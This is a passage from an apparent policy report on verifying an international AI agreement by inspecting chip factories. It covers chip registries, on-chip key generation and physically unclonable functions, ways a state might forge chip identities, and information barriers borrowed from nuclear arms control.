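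The inspectors monitored the exits but had no right to walk through the production halls. They could examine only shipments large enough to contain a banned missile or its longest stage, and could look inside no more than eight missile canisters a year. These limits protected the host's secrets and probably made the arrangement easier to accept.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* finds no known major failure in the verification systems of the INF Treaty or the two later treaties on long-range weapons, START and New START. There were at most a few known attempts at serious violations, and the systems detected all of them. Those systems used satellites and other intelligence as well as inspectors at the gates, so their record doesn't show how well gate monitoring would work alone. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections for intermediate-range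 missiles before extending them to long-range ones. Chip inspections could similarly start with one production line or chip model.

Watching the gates worked for missiles because missiles are large. The banned Soviet SS-20 was more than 16 metres long, whereas an Ascend 950 compute die is about 2 centimetres wide and weighs less than a gram. The dies for 10,000 chips would weigh about 15 kilograms and fit into a suitcase. Inspectors at a chip factory's gates would have to search bags and clothing as well as lorries, and would still need to go inside to count wafers and check masks. The INF Treaty is therefore good evidence that rivals can accept permanent foreign inspectors, but weaker evidence that they would accept them beside the production machines.

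### Which chips deserve the most scrutiny

Inspectors would not have the resources to apply every measure to every product. Ilhan and colleagues develop a threat model covering design through manufacturing and identify the attacks that would do the most damage. They find no single countermeasure sufficient, so they recommend several layers of protection, with the strongest reserved for the products and production steps where a successful attack would matter most. They call these levels tiered assurances.

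For China's chips, the top tier would include AI processors, and especially the production steps that form the security block. Chips that link processors might come next, along with any memory that contains its own controllers. Phone processors could go in the lowest tier, since a trojan in one would hardly affect an AI agreement.

If inspectors ignored wafers labelled as phone processors, the best way for a state to hide AI chips would be to give them that label. Inspectors would therefore need to count wafers and check the masks even in the lowest tier. These checks would be enough to show what kind of chip each wafer carried, and inspectors could skip the search for trojans in that tier.

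Ilhan and colleagues suggest that neutral third parties could do the verification and that technical methods could let companies share data without exposing all of it. A neutral body would gain access to a factory more easily than a rival's officials. It might struggle to recruit, however, because much of the world's experience of advanced chipmaking is in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and the United States, and China might not regard people from those places as neutral. Scher and colleagues especially support independent verification by the United States and China. The two approaches could be combined by basing a neutral team in the factory and giving the rival state the right to recheck its findings.

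### What could be ready within a year

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) first published in November 2024, gives factory inspection its highest feasibility rating and estimates that designing and implementing it would take less than a year. Inspectors would check a factory's capacity and look for unauthorised production. MIRI gives the same rating to registering production sites, and lower ratings to documenting the supply chain and evaluating chip designs.

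| Task | Feasibility | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Register important production sites | High | Under 1 year |
| Inspect and continuously monitor factories | High | Under 1 year |
| Document every transfer along the supply chain | Medium | 1–3 years |
| Evaluate chip designs and test sample chips | Medium | 1–4 years |

"High" means that MIRI's researchers knew of no major technical obstacle. "Medium" means that the task needs some new technology that fewer than 200 experts working for a year could probably develop. Both ratings assume worldwide political determination comparable to America's after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The researchers describe their assumptions as very optimistic and have low confidence in most of the estimates.

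The one-year estimate seems reasonable for counting and watching. Cameras, seals and inventory audits already exist, and inspectors could start with wafers while engineers worked on better records. But MIRI's description of factory inspection also includes checking that the factory builds the agreed features into its chips, and one year looks much too short for that. An inspector can confirm that a factory used an approved mask, but approval means little until reviewers have searched the design for trojans and bypasses. Britain's review of Huawei's telecoms code took a decade to match source code to finished products in a modest number of cases.

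An agreement could still benefit from early factory access. If inspectors started counting in the first year, they would know how many chips existed and where they went, even though they couldn't yet verify what the chips did. They could also store a few wafers from each batch under joint seal and examine them once the laboratory was ready.

### Undeclared factories

None of this helps if the state makes chips in a factory that inspectors don't know about. Nuclear inspections once had this weakness because the IAEA's original system concentrated on declared sites. It repeatedly failed to detect secret ones, and Iraq came close to building a weapon despite inspections. Governments then gave inspectors stronger powers to investigate undeclared sites.

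A secret factory for advanced chips would be harder to build than a secret data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that covert factories cannot make frontier AI chips today because they would have to be too large and complex, and they expect this to remain true for the next few years. One of their reasons is that the supply chain depends on a handful of companies, such as TSMC and the Dutch lithography firm ASML. China depends less on these companies, since it already makes AI chips without TSMC and is trying to replace its foreign suppliers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect covert factories to become feasible if dangerous AI eventually requires fewer or simpler chips, although hidden data centres would probably become a serious problem first.

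The most practical safeguard is to track the manufacturing equipment. Aarne and Petrie propose registering important machines and inspecting them at random to confirm that each is still on its declared production line. A lithography machine is much harder to hide than a box of wafers, and its maker knows who bought it. The register would be less reliable for machines made in China, because the inspected state would also supply the sales records. Inspectors would then have to visit the equipment makers and count machines there as carefully as they count wafers at SMIC.

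## Chip identities, cryptographic keys and counterfeit chips

Inspectors may check the masks, count the wafers and examine a sample of dies. They can rely on those checks for a chip in a data centre only if they can show that it came from the same production run. The chip's serial number and signing key are supposed to link it to that run, but the inspected state created both.

### Counterfeits from the original maker

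Under a treaty, a counterfeit would be either a chip that passes as an approved one but lacks working governance features, or an unregistered chip that carries the identity of a registered one. A die that the factory should have scrapped, with a faulty security block but working arithmetic circuits, could become either kind.

In ordinary counterfeiting, a dealer strips used chips from old circuit boards, cleans them, prints a newer date on them and sells them as new. The chipmaker loses sales, so it helps buyers identify the fakes. Under a treaty, however, the chipmaker could produce the counterfeits itself, on the same machines as the approved chips.

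Most checks that buyers use are therefore weaker here. Markings are worthless as evidence because the maker can print any serial number. A package X-ray would expose a missing or extra die, but a twin from the same packaging line would look normal. Electrical comparison catches worn and lower-grade parts and might catch a chip whose log plainly fails, but a twin made from a good die would pass.

Provenance records are still partly useful when the inspected state makes its own chips. The state could falsify the records it signs, but SEMI also calls for outside audits, which would add independent evidence about any steps the auditors watched.

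### The chip registry

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) proposes a registry that follows each advanced AI chip from the factory to its destruction, much as nuclear inspectors account for uranium, and considers it feasible in the near term. For a chip made by the inspected state, each entry would need:

- the wafer that each compute die came from, and its position on that wafer
- the chip's serial number and public key
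- physical measurements that inspectors took themselves
- the chip's owner, location and current status

Inspectors would start a chip's entry while its dies were still on the wafer and then follow the dies into the package. An Ascend 950 has two compute dies, so the entry must cover both, or the factory could pair an approved die with an altered one. *InterPUF* (2026) describes a way to authenticate the separate dies in one package, but it treats their circuitry as opaque and does not cover dies that are malicious by design.

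With a registry, inspectors can count the chips in a server room and compare the identities of a few with the entries for that room. Aarne and Petrie add that inspectors need to know who holds each chip before they can blame anyone for a violation. They also suggest that chips record when they lose power, so that operators have to explain any period without power in which someone could have tampered with them.

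*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) calls for an identifier that nobody can change after manufacture, but leaves supply-chain attacks out of scope. Such an identifier stops an operator from relabelling a chip, though a factory could still burn the same number into two chips.

Even schemes that avoid trusting the other side's chips depend on a registry. In an online discussion of *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a reader objected that the proposal needed at least trusted chip tracking, and the person who replied agreed.

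### How a chip gets its secret

Anyone can copy a serial number, so a chip proves its identity with a private key. The CHIPS Alliance (2025), the industry group behind the open security block Caliptra, sets out the process in version 2.0 of Caliptra's specification:

1. The chip's own random number generator, or a machine outside the chip, produces a 512-bit random number. This is the root secret.
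2. The factory burns the root secret into fuses, which are tiny elements that can change only once. The fuses hold it in scrambled form.
3. When the chip powers up, its hardware unscrambles the secret and derives a private key and a matching public key. The private key never leaves the security block.
4. The chip sends out its public key, and the maker signs a certificate stating that this key belongs to a genuine chip.

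If an outside machine produced the root secret, the maker can keep a copy. The scrambling offers little protection, because the maker can also know the unscrambling key, which is part of the chip's hardware. An ordinary computer with the root secret can derive the same private key as the chip. A signature is just the result of a calculation with that key, so inspectors cannot tell the computer's signatures from the chip's.

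*A Taxonomy of operational security considerations for manufacturer installed keys* (Richardson, 2025) describes another common method, in which a chip supplier burns a secret seed into each chip and sends a copy to the company that builds the finished device. Both companies can then derive the private key.

The CHIPS Alliance advises makers to ask whether their equipment could leak a root secret or put the same one into several chips. It expects makers to have good commercial reasons to prevent both, but a government that wants to forge logs has an incentive to allow them.

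The rules for Estonia's national identity cards required each card's chip to create its own private key. In *Estonian Electronic Identity Card*, Parsovs (2020) analysed published certificates and found that the manufacturer had generated some keys outside the chips and had put copies of the same key into different people's cards. The newspaper Postimees reports that the clue was two cards with similar public keys, and quotes an official who called the breach a procedural mistake. The University of Tartu reports that Parsovs also described the cards' security certification as "just a formality".

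The breach came to light because the manufacturer was careless. If it had put each key into only one card and secretly kept a copy, the certificates would have looked normal.

### Creating the key under joint observation

One remedy is for the chip to create its own secret while inspectors watch, so that no outside machine handles the secret. Flashbots' *ZTEE*, an essay on trustworthy chip supply chains, rejects secrets that come from outside the chip. It suggests storing the secret in memory that only the chip's random number generator can write to.

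Watching the process cannot show that the generator's secrets are random. A trojan could produce each secret by encrypting the chip's serial number with a key that the maker knows. The secrets would still pass every statistical test for randomness, but the maker could recalculate any of them later.

Even an accidental flaw can expose keys that a chip creates itself. In 2017 Czech researchers found that security chips from the German company Infineon generated keys in a way that let an attacker work out some private keys from the public ones. The flaw affected Estonian cards and perhaps 17 million Spanish ones, according to IT Pro's *Ex-Estonian president*. Estonia's former president Toomas Hendrik Ilves said Infineon had known of the flaw for about six months before the researchers told Estonia.

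Inspectors can reduce their dependence on the generator by adding their own number. Caliptra has 32 bytes of spare fuses that a buyer can program after delivery. The chip then derives a new key from both the root secret and the buyer's number, so a thief who has only the root secret cannot calculate the new key. OpenTitan's *Identities and Root Keys* describes a similar key based on secrets from the chip's creator and its owner. Under a treaty, the inspecting state would supply the buyer's number, and neither state could forge signatures using only what it had contributed.

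Inspectors would have to add the number in person with their own equipment, because someone with the root secret could impersonate the chip over a network. The number would also have to stay secret for years in a building that the inspected state controls. Caliptra's threat model excludes attackers who open the chip, and Flashbots notes that blown fuses are relatively large and hard to protect. A trojan could also leak the number as soon as inspectors added it.

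### Physically unclonable functions

A physically unclonable function (PUF) derives a secret from tiny manufacturing differences, so the chip doesn't have to store it. The most common kind uses ordinary memory cells. Each cell settles at 0 or 1 when the power comes on, and most settle the same way every time because the transistors within each cell differ slightly. *Physical Layer Security* (2020) describes how a verifier records a PUF's responses to a set of challenges, then later repeats a challenge and compares the new response with the record.

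If inspectors record the start-up values of 4,096 cells and 5 per cent of them change between readings, the same chip will differ from its record in about 205 cells. Another chip will differ in about 2,048, because about half of its cells will match by chance. *Physically Unclonable Functions for Secure IoT Authentication and Hardware-Anchored AI Model Integrity* (2026) reviews how voltage, temperature and ageing make cells flip. A chip therefore has to correct these errors before it can turn the pattern into a key.

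The word "unclonable" refers to a PUF's microscopic structure, but a dishonest maker only has to copy its responses. *Using Preformed Resistive Random Access Memory* (2025) points out that a memory-based PUF has few enough responses to record them all. The maker could also replace the PUF with a circuit that calculates random-looking responses from a secret key. According to *A formal definition and a new security mechanism of physical unclonable functions* (2012), nobody could distinguish these responses from real ones, and the maker could easily clone the device. For optical PUFs, *Clones of the Unclonable* (2022) shows how a maker could even produce physical duplicates that outsiders still could not copy.

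A real PUF can contain a trojan too. In *TroPUF* (2026), researchers hid trojans inside PUFs based on signal delays, and the chips behaved normally until the trojans became active. A PUF also doesn't show that the rest of the chip can be trusted. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* notes that a PUF could show this only if its key depended on the chip's entire circuitry.

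PUFs may be more useful to inspectors as fingerprints than as sources of keys. If microscope images of sampled chips show ordinary memory cells, a factory would find it extremely hard to make a second chip with the same start-up pattern.

### Certificates from both sides, and revocation

A maker that issues certificates alone can certify any key, including one stored on a computer and not in a chip. An agreement could require a second signature from the inspecting state, whose inspectors would sign only after matching the chip to its wafer record and watching it create its key. At 1.5 million chips a year, they would have to sign for about three chips a minute around the clock, so machines would have to do the signing under supervision. The CHIPS Alliance warns that someone between the chip and the certificate issuer could substitute another public key, so inspectors should connect their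 own reader directly to the chip.

Each state would have to protect its signing key for decades. Richardson describes organisations that keep their most important keys offline and split the secrets needed to access them among several people. The body that guards the master key for internet domain names had to have a vault drilled when it failed to open. If one state lost its signing key or refused to use it, no new chip could get a certificate, so the agreement would need a procedure for replacing the key.

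Apple uses a related safeguard for AI servers that Google runs on its behalf. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a permanent ledger of the hardware and, for the most sensitive components, attestation that depends on at least two independent vendors. Two Chinese vendors would not be independent in this sense, because the same government could instruct both.

The parties can revoke a stolen key, meaning that they stop accepting its signatures, but only after someone discovers the theft. Baker and colleagues consider revocation necessary when the designer is untrusted, and note that it is already a common function. To help detect theft, Flashbots proposes making each chip sign a fresh random number every few minutes or hours, because some methods of extracting a key take hours and probably destroy the chip. A missed reply would warn of a possible theft, but these checks would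 not detect a copy of the key that the maker had kept from the beginning.

Revocation can also be slow. In February of one year, Estonia's authorities learned about the keys generated outside the chips, and about 12,500 affected cards were still in use the next year.

An agreement must also settle who can revoke a key. If both states had to consent, the inspected state could protect its own forged identities by refusing. If one state could act alone and revocation disabled the chip, that state could shut down its rival's data centres. A safer rule would let either state reject a key as evidence without disabling the chip.

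| Remedy | What it prevents | What it still assumes about the silicon |
|---|---|---|
| Key created on the chip under observation | Outside equipment copying the secret | The random number generator is honest and nothing leaks the key |
| Number added by inspectors | Forgery by a maker that kept the root secret | The chip really uses the number, and nobody can read it afterwards |
| PUF | Theft of a secret stored in fuses | The circuit is a real PUF, and nobody has recorded its responses |
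| Certificates from both sides | Certificates for chips that inspectors never saw | The certified key exists only inside that chip |
| Revocation | Further use of a key known to be stolen | Any replacement key is safe from the same leak |

Inspectors can test most of these assumptions only by examining the security block. Caliptra covers about a quarter of a square millimetre. One microscope working at the speed of the 2023 imaging test, but with pixels half as wide, could photograph one layer of the block in about a day and a half.

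### Permanent start-up code and reference values

The first program that a chip runs determines what the chip measures and reports about itself. This program is often permanent. Baker and colleagues cite Apple's start-up code, in which researchers found flaws that no update could repair.

A chip starts up in a chain. The permanent code calculates a hash of the next program, checks its signature and runs it, and that program does the same for the one after it. The chip can combine the hashes into a running value:

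*mᵢ = H(mᵢ₋₁ ∥ H(pᵢ))*

Here *H* is the hash function, *pᵢ* is the program at step *i*, and ∥ means joining two values end to end. If anyone alters a program, the value at that step and every later one will change. The permanent code is the weak point because no earlier program measures it. That code could run an altered program but enter the approved program's hash.

If the masks contain the permanent code, every chip made from those masks has the same code. Inspectors can then check it for the whole production run by examining the masks and reading the code from images of a few chips. Corrections to the code that are stored in fuses are harder to check because they can differ from chip to chip. The CHIPS Alliance requires chips to include such corrections in their measurements.

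The later programs can change, and normally only the designer approves updates. Caliptra's own firmware needs signatures from both the maker and the owner. Under a treaty, the inspecting state could provide the second signature.

Inspectors also need reference values, the measurements that a compliant chip should report. Baker and colleagues suggest that the two sides create these values together on a machine that keeps the code confidential. The two sides would first agree on the permanent code and on settings such as whether debugging is off. They would then load the inspected state's firmware into software that emulates the chip, run the start-up sequence and release only the resulting hashes. Once both sides had signed the list of hashes, inspectors could compare any chip's report with it.

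This method requires a machine that both sides trust. Baker and colleagues accept that confidentiality technology is secure only on hardware that the inspecting state has other reasons to trust. Running the emulation on machines from different suppliers and comparing the hashes would help expose a machine that gave false results. Someone must also review the firmware, because the reference values cannot show that it is harmless.

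Even a correct report describes only one moment. An operator could start the approved firmware, answer the inspectors' query and then switch to other firmware. Baker and colleagues suggest a counter that can only go up and that advances on every clock cycle without approved firmware. They also suggest randomly timed queries that the chip must answer quickly.

### Two chips with one identity

Suppose the registry lists chip 417,208 in Hall A. The factory kept a copy of everything needed to derive the chip's private key and put that copy into a second die, which it had reported as a reject. This twin has no working log, and the operator installs it in Hall B, 600 kilometres away, where the registry lists 9,999 chips. The original keeps signing accurate logs while the twin does unrecorded work.

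| Check | Would it reveal the twin? |
|---|---|
| Verify signatures and certificates | No, the twin has a valid key and a copy of the certificate |
| Search the registry for repeated public keys | No, the registry has only one entry for the key |
| Send a challenge over the network | No, if the operator lets only the original reply |
| Measure the reply time to locate the chip | No, it shows that one holder of the key is near Hall A, not that there is no other |
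| Count every chip in Hall B | Yes, there are 10,000 chips instead of 9,999 |
| Read the identities of 500 random chips in Hall B | Only if the sample includes the twin, a 5 per cent chance |
| Look for log numbers that appear twice | No, the twin keeps no log, though a twin with a working log would reuse the original's numbers for different work |

The random check is much stronger if the operator uses many twins. If 60 of 10,000 chips were twins, a sample of 500 would include at least one about 95 per cent of the time.

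Baker and colleagues also propose that chips in a cluster check one another's certificates, which would keep out unregistered chips. The twin would pass this check unless the neighbouring chips also had a list of the identities that belonged in Hall B.

A more careful operator would replace a registered chip in Hall B with its twin, so that the count, serial number and location matched the registry. Inspectors could still detect the swap by comparing the twin's start-up memory pattern with the one they recorded at registration, unless the twin had a circuit that imitated the original's pattern. Cameras controlled by the inspectors might also have recorded the swap.

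The operator might not need a twin, because an ordinary computer with a copy of the key can sign innocent-looking logs to replace the real ones, and inspectors will find no second chip. Baker and colleagues suggest that each chip securely store a count of the logs it has signed. Suppose the chip has signed 5,200 logs and the operator hands over 5,000, some of them forged. If inspectors asked for the count over a network, the computer could reply with 5,000. If they connected their own reader to the chip and asked it to sign the count together with a fresh random number, a chip working as intended would report 5,200.

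The operator could respond by forging exactly 5,200 logs, so the chip should also store a running hash of their contents. Inspectors would then notice if even one log had changed, as long as the circuits that store the count and the hash work as specified.

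## Protecting the chip maker's secrets during inspection

Inspectors would need source designs, mask files, factory records and finished chips. The inspected state might refuse to hand these over even if it was obeying the agreement. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, call this the transparency-security tradeoff, in which the openness that proves compliance may also make a state less secure. A cheating state could also cite security as its reason for refusing, so inspectors need methods that an honest state would have little reason to refuse.

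### What the inspected state could lose

The most obvious loss is trade secrets in the design, such as how Huawei arranges its arithmetic cores and moves data between them. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the cost of designing a leading AI chip on a 5 nanometre process at more than $500 million. Competitors can already photograph any chip they can buy, so the layout of an older chip is not much of a secret. But reviewers would need the source design, which is far easier to understand, months before the chip went on sale. The damage would fade fairly quickly, since Huawei plans a new generation every year.

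Manufacturing know-how, which belongs mainly to SMIC, includes the standard cells, the adjustments that make masks print reliably, and the yield records. SMIC makes its finest patterns without the best lithography machines, and competitors would like to know how. American officials could also learn from an inspection which foreign machines and materials SMIC still depends on, and so which export controls would hurt it most. The know-how stays valuable for longer than a single chip design, because Huawei plans to use the N+3 process for both the Ascend 950 and the 960.

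The most serious leak would be of weaknesses that a rival's intelligence service could exploit. A reviewer who finds an accidental flaw in the start-up code could secretly pass it to a spy agency instead of reporting it, and the inspected state couldn't tell whether the reviewers had reported every flaw they found. Britain's reviewers reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues in Huawei's telecoms products in a single year, so we can realistically expect some in a chip. A flaw in the circuits would remain for as long as the chips were in use, including in government data centres.

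Governance features can have flaws. In the 1990s the US National Security Agency backed the Clipper chip, which was meant to give the government access to encryption keys in consumer devices. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, a researcher at AT&T revealed a major design flaw in 1994 that let users keep the encryption while blocking the government's access.

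An agreement could compensate Huawei or SMIC for leaked trade secrets, but no payment would make up for a rival using security weaknesses in the chips to get into military computers. The inspected state would therefore probably bargain over commercial secrets and resist most strongly any inspection that could reveal those weaknesses.

### The dispute over Nvidia's H20

China has already accused an American company of building hidden functions into AI chips. On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. The US government had allowed H20 sales to resume about two weeks earlier. The regulator noted that US lawmakers wanted tracking functions in exported chips. It added that American AI experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technologies as mature, TRT World (2025) reported.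 Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely, according to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*.

The regulator also told Nvidia to submit "relevant proof materials", according to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025). Nvidia had to persuade a suspicious government that a chip with billions of transistors had no hidden function, and documents it had written itself could not prove this. Huawei would be in much the same position under a treaty.

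Beijing's suspicion did not lead to a lasting ban on Nvidia's chips. In January 2026 China allowed three of its largest technology companies to buy the H200, another Nvidia chip, according to a Reuters report cited by the Washington Examiner. The decision suggests that China will accept some risk when it needs the computing power. Beijing may also have had commercial motives in the dispute, since CSIS notes that it has used American export controls to justify investment in its own chipmakers.

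The fear still has some basis. Newsroom America reports that one option in the Chip Security Act would make chips signal their location. In November 2026, after spying allegations involving Nvidia, Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) reported that Congress would probably tighten the law on China's access to AI chips. At the end of that month, CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* (2026) reported that Nvidia was expanding its own tracking.

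Supporters of the Act say it would not lead to remote shutdown. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* says the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches, but the clause it quotes says only that nobody may read the bill as requiring them. That would do little to reassure a Chinese buyer.

Under a treaty, the Chinese government would probably be suspicious of any circuit that American engineers helped design, or any secret number that inspectors loaded into a chip. It would have less reason to object if the governance feature could report on the chip but not disable it, and if Chinese engineers had checked the complete design.

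### Ways to disclose less

One option is to show inspectors only the security block. If the block used an open design such as Caliptra, the commercial loss would be close to zero. But the inspecting state would have to trust that the block controlled the rest of the chip.

The inspected state could reduce that problem by also disclosing the path that commands take, while blacking out the arithmetic cores. The inspecting state would then have to trust that the blacked-out areas contained only arithmetic cores. Software could check whether the hidden areas were identical without showing them to anyone, but it would miss a trojan if the same one were in every core.

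Another option is for reviewers to read the files on the owner's premises, in a guarded room with computers that have no outside connection, and leave with only their findings and a hash of the files. This would prevent bulk copying, but a good engineer could still remember a clever circuit or a useful flaw. The inspecting state would also have to trust the computers. If the host supplied them, they could display a design without the trojan in the real file, but calculate the hash from the real file. Reviewers could bring their own computers and leave them behind to be destroyed, but the host would then worry about hidden transmitters.

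A neutral laboratory would hold the files and sample chips outside both states and release only its conclusions. Harack and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for AI computing, in which a data centre verified by both sides runs computations without revealing private data. The inspecting state would have to trust that the laboratory's staff were competent, and that the inspected state had not recruited any of them or tampered with the microscopes. The inspected state would have similar fears about the inspecting state. A laboratory that held the designs of ten Chinese chip companies would also be a target for major intelligence services.

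The least revealing option is software that compares microscope images with the approved layout and reports only whether they match. It could work like this:

1. Both states agree on the comparison program and record its hash.
2. The inspected state loads the approved layout into a sealed computer, which checks the layout's hash.
3. The microscope sends its pictures directly to that computer.
4. The computer displays "match" or "no match", and the two sides then erase or destroy its memory.

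The inspecting state would have to trust the computer, the microscope and the earlier review of the layout.

False alarms are another problem. An Ascend 950 would produce about 560,000 of them at the rate in the best 28 nanometre test, so a program that allowed no differences would reject every unaltered chip. Raising the limit to 560,000 differences would let through a trojan of a few dozen cells.

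The computer could instead release a small picture of each cell it flagged. That would show only about one cell in 16,000, and a picture of a single standard cell reveals little about the design around it. The pictures would still reveal something about SMIC's cells, so the inspected state would give up a little manufacturing know-how to protect its design.

Even one-word answers can leak information if inspectors choose the questions. If they could submit any layout and ask whether it matched, 20 well-chosen guesses could distinguish among about a million possible circuits. The agreement should therefore fix the layout in advance and limit the number of comparisons.

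### Information barriers in nuclear arms control

Nuclear inspectors have worked on this problem since the late 1980s. They can measure an object's radiation to confirm that it is a real warhead before the host dismantles it. But a detailed measurement would reveal how much plutonium or uranium the warhead contains and how its designers arranged it. An information barrier is a device that makes the measurement, analyses it internally and shows only pass or fail.

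The host must be sure that the device doesn't leak secrets, and arms-control researchers call the checks for this "certification". The inspectors must be sure that the displayed result is true, and the checks for this are called "authentication". Satisfying only one side is fairly easy. For example, a box that the host builds and guards will protect the host's secrets, but Princeton Engineering (2019) quotes the objection that the host could make the box show a green light whenever it wanted.

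Some information barriers used in warhead inspections test attributes, such as whether the object contains more than an agreed amount of plutonium. Others compare the object with a template, a stored measurement of a warhead that both sides accept as real. Templates allow quicker measurements with simpler detectors, but the template is secret and someone has to guard it. Comparing a chip with an approved layout is similar to the template method.

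### What the British and Norwegian trials found

Britain and Norway began developing a barrier together in 2007, the first such project between a state with nuclear weapons and one without. Their paper *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) describes a portable, battery-powered device built from ordinary commercial parts. It measures gamma rays and reports whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 is above an agreed threshold.

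The team tested early versions of the device on harmless substitutes for plutonium. In autumn 2012 it tested the device on real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland, with European nuclear inspectors present. The samples weighed hundreds of grams and had a range of isotope ratios. The team then changed the analysis to make it more accurate, and in 2014 tested it on internationally recognised reference samples. By 2015 the device could confirm weapons-grade plutonium in a laboratory. Norway and the United Kingdom still called it a research tool and warned that using it in real inspections would be difficult.

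The team also wrote the software in both a high-level language and assembly code to learn which would be easier to authenticate. Engineers can read the high-level language fairly easily, but it needs a compiler, while assembly code is harder to read but much closer to the final code. Chip reviewers face a similar choice between the readable source design and the layout that the factory uses.

In December 2010, Norwegian inspectors visited Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment in an exercise to test access to a sensitive site. British staff played a host who put security first, withholding the building plans and refusing to discuss how the warhead containers were made. The inspectors could not identify possible routes for removing material, judge whether the seals would work, or rule out a faked radiation measurement. Safety rules also shortened their time inside. They left unsure how the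 activities they had discussed fitted into the dismantling process.

The exercise failed even though both countries wanted it to be useful, which is a warning for chip inspections. A chip maker could grant every written right of access and still leave inspectors confused about what they had seen. Norway and the United Kingdom recommend that both sides hold detailed discussions and agree on procedures before any visit. They also suggest asking why each piece of information is secret. For example, a host might be able to disclose the position of a security camera if it protected the building in other ways. Similarly, SMIC might disclose the route wafers take without disclosing the recipe for each step.

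### Very simple and vintage processors

Other researchers have tried to make the barrier's electronics simple enough for both sides to understand completely. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) describes a barrier based on an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its 6502 processor has only 4,237 transistors. Enthusiasts had already photographed the chip, worked out its full circuit and built a large replica from separate transistors.

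| Barrier | Main processor | Clock speed |
|---|---|---|
| British-Norwegian device | ATmega 2560 | 16 MHz |
| Kütt and Glaser's group, 2015 | Xilinx Zynq-7010 | 866 MHz |
| Kütt and Glaser, 2019 | MOS 6502 | 1 MHz |

The design's age also helps, because its makers in the 1970s could hardly have planted a backdoor to defeat an inspection device that nobody had yet imagined.

The 2019 device records about 262,000 gamma rays, sorts them into 12 energy ranges and compares the totals with the template:

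*χ² = Σ (Mᵢ − Tᵢ)² / Tᵢ*

*Mᵢ* is the measured count in range *i*, and *Tᵢ* is the template's count. If the template has 10,000 counts in one range and the device measures 10,100, that range adds 1 to the score. If the device measures 11,000, the range adds 100. Kütt and Glaser set the pass mark at 100 for their test, but two states would have to negotiate their own.

Researchers measured a cobalt source 150 times, then added a weak caesium source and took another 150 measurements. The scores fell into two clearly separate groups. At a typical count rate, each measurement would take two to three minutes. The experiment showed that a very primitive computer can do the calculation, although the test objects were small laboratory sources, not warheads.

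The trial did not show that the 6502 in the device was unaltered. Factories still make this processor, so a host could order an altered one. Kütt and Glaser planned to look for ways to check the chip with high-resolution X-rays or prove its age. Their device also needed a modern power supply and a chip to convert the detector's signals into numbers.

Kütt and Glaser concluded that no barrier in about 30 years of work had satisfied both the host and the inspector. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) lists further field demonstrations, including one in 2022, but describes authentication as an open problem.

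### Building the equipment together and choosing it at random

Both the host and the inspectors want to be the last to examine a device in private. MacArthur and colleagues propose that the two sides design it together and that neither include a "black box" the other doesn't fully understand. Random selection among copies of the device then lets the host make the last private check, because the inspectors can examine other copies at home.

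The same procedure could protect a computer that compares chip images with a secret layout. Suppose the host supplies ten copies of the computer, and inspectors randomly choose one to use and three to examine. The host has the best chance of cheating undetected if it rigs two copies. There is then a 13 per cent chance that inspectors use a rigged copy and examine only honest ones, and a 53 per cent chance that they examine at least one rigged copy. These figures assume that the inspectors' laboratory always recognises a rigged copy. Recognising one would be much easier with a 6502 than with a modern processor.

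Public trials have tested only parts of this approach. MacArthur and colleagues report that the AVNG project partly demonstrated joint development, while the AVMP project explored some of the issues but was not truly joint. They knew of no comprehensive study of what testing a host would allow on site. Testing a warhead detector properly requires kilograms of plutonium or uranium, which the host owns and handles, so it is hard to test the device with an unknown object.

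Chip inspectors could test the comparison computer more easily, because they could use ordinary commercial chips and layouts with planted differences, which would reveal nothing secret. A rigged computer might still work correctly until it received a hidden signal, so inspectors would also need to examine copies of it.

### Where the comparison with chips breaks down

An information barrier has one small job, so its designers can leave out almost everything else. Geelhood (2001) sets out rules for equipment that inspectors can authenticate. The hardware should be simple, have no unnecessary functions and be easy to examine, and the builders should disable any parts they don't use. An AI accelerator breaks most of these rules because its owner needs it to be fast and to run many kinds of program. An Ascend 950 has roughly 90 billion transistors, about 21 million times as many as a 6502 processor.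 Inspectors also can't trust it on the grounds of age, as they might a 6502, because Chinese engineers are designing these chips while other governments discuss how to inspect them.

Even the computer that compares images would be hard to keep simple. With pixels 5 nanometres wide, an image of one layer of both Ascend 950 compute dies would contain about 32 trillion pixels. At only ten clock cycles per pixel, enough for about three instructions, a 6502 processor would take ten years to process them.

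A small security block would take much less time to process. Petrie's block of 40,000 transistors would fill about 14 million pixels per layer, which a 6502 could read in two or three minutes at the same speed. If a useful comparison took 100 times as long, it would still take only about four hours. The microscope would contain modern electronics, so the two sides would have to authenticate it too.

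A simple barrier could protect secrets while inspectors checked the block, but the block's design could be public anyway. Most of the valuable secrets are in the rest of the chip, where a comparison needs powerful computers that are hard to trust.

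## Arrangements that rely less on the inspected state's chip

An agreement could move the important checks from the inspected state's chips to devices that the inspecting state supplies, or to the cables that connect the chips to the outside world. The inspected state would then gain much less from hiding a trojan in its chips.

### The case against a rival's silicon

Cankaya's working draft for MIRI makes the strongest case for moving the checks off the inspected state's chip. It urges researchers to put much less effort into general-purpose processors and AI accelerators that two rival states would both trust. The main reason is that inspectors can't prove that a chip has no trojan, only that their methods didn't find one.

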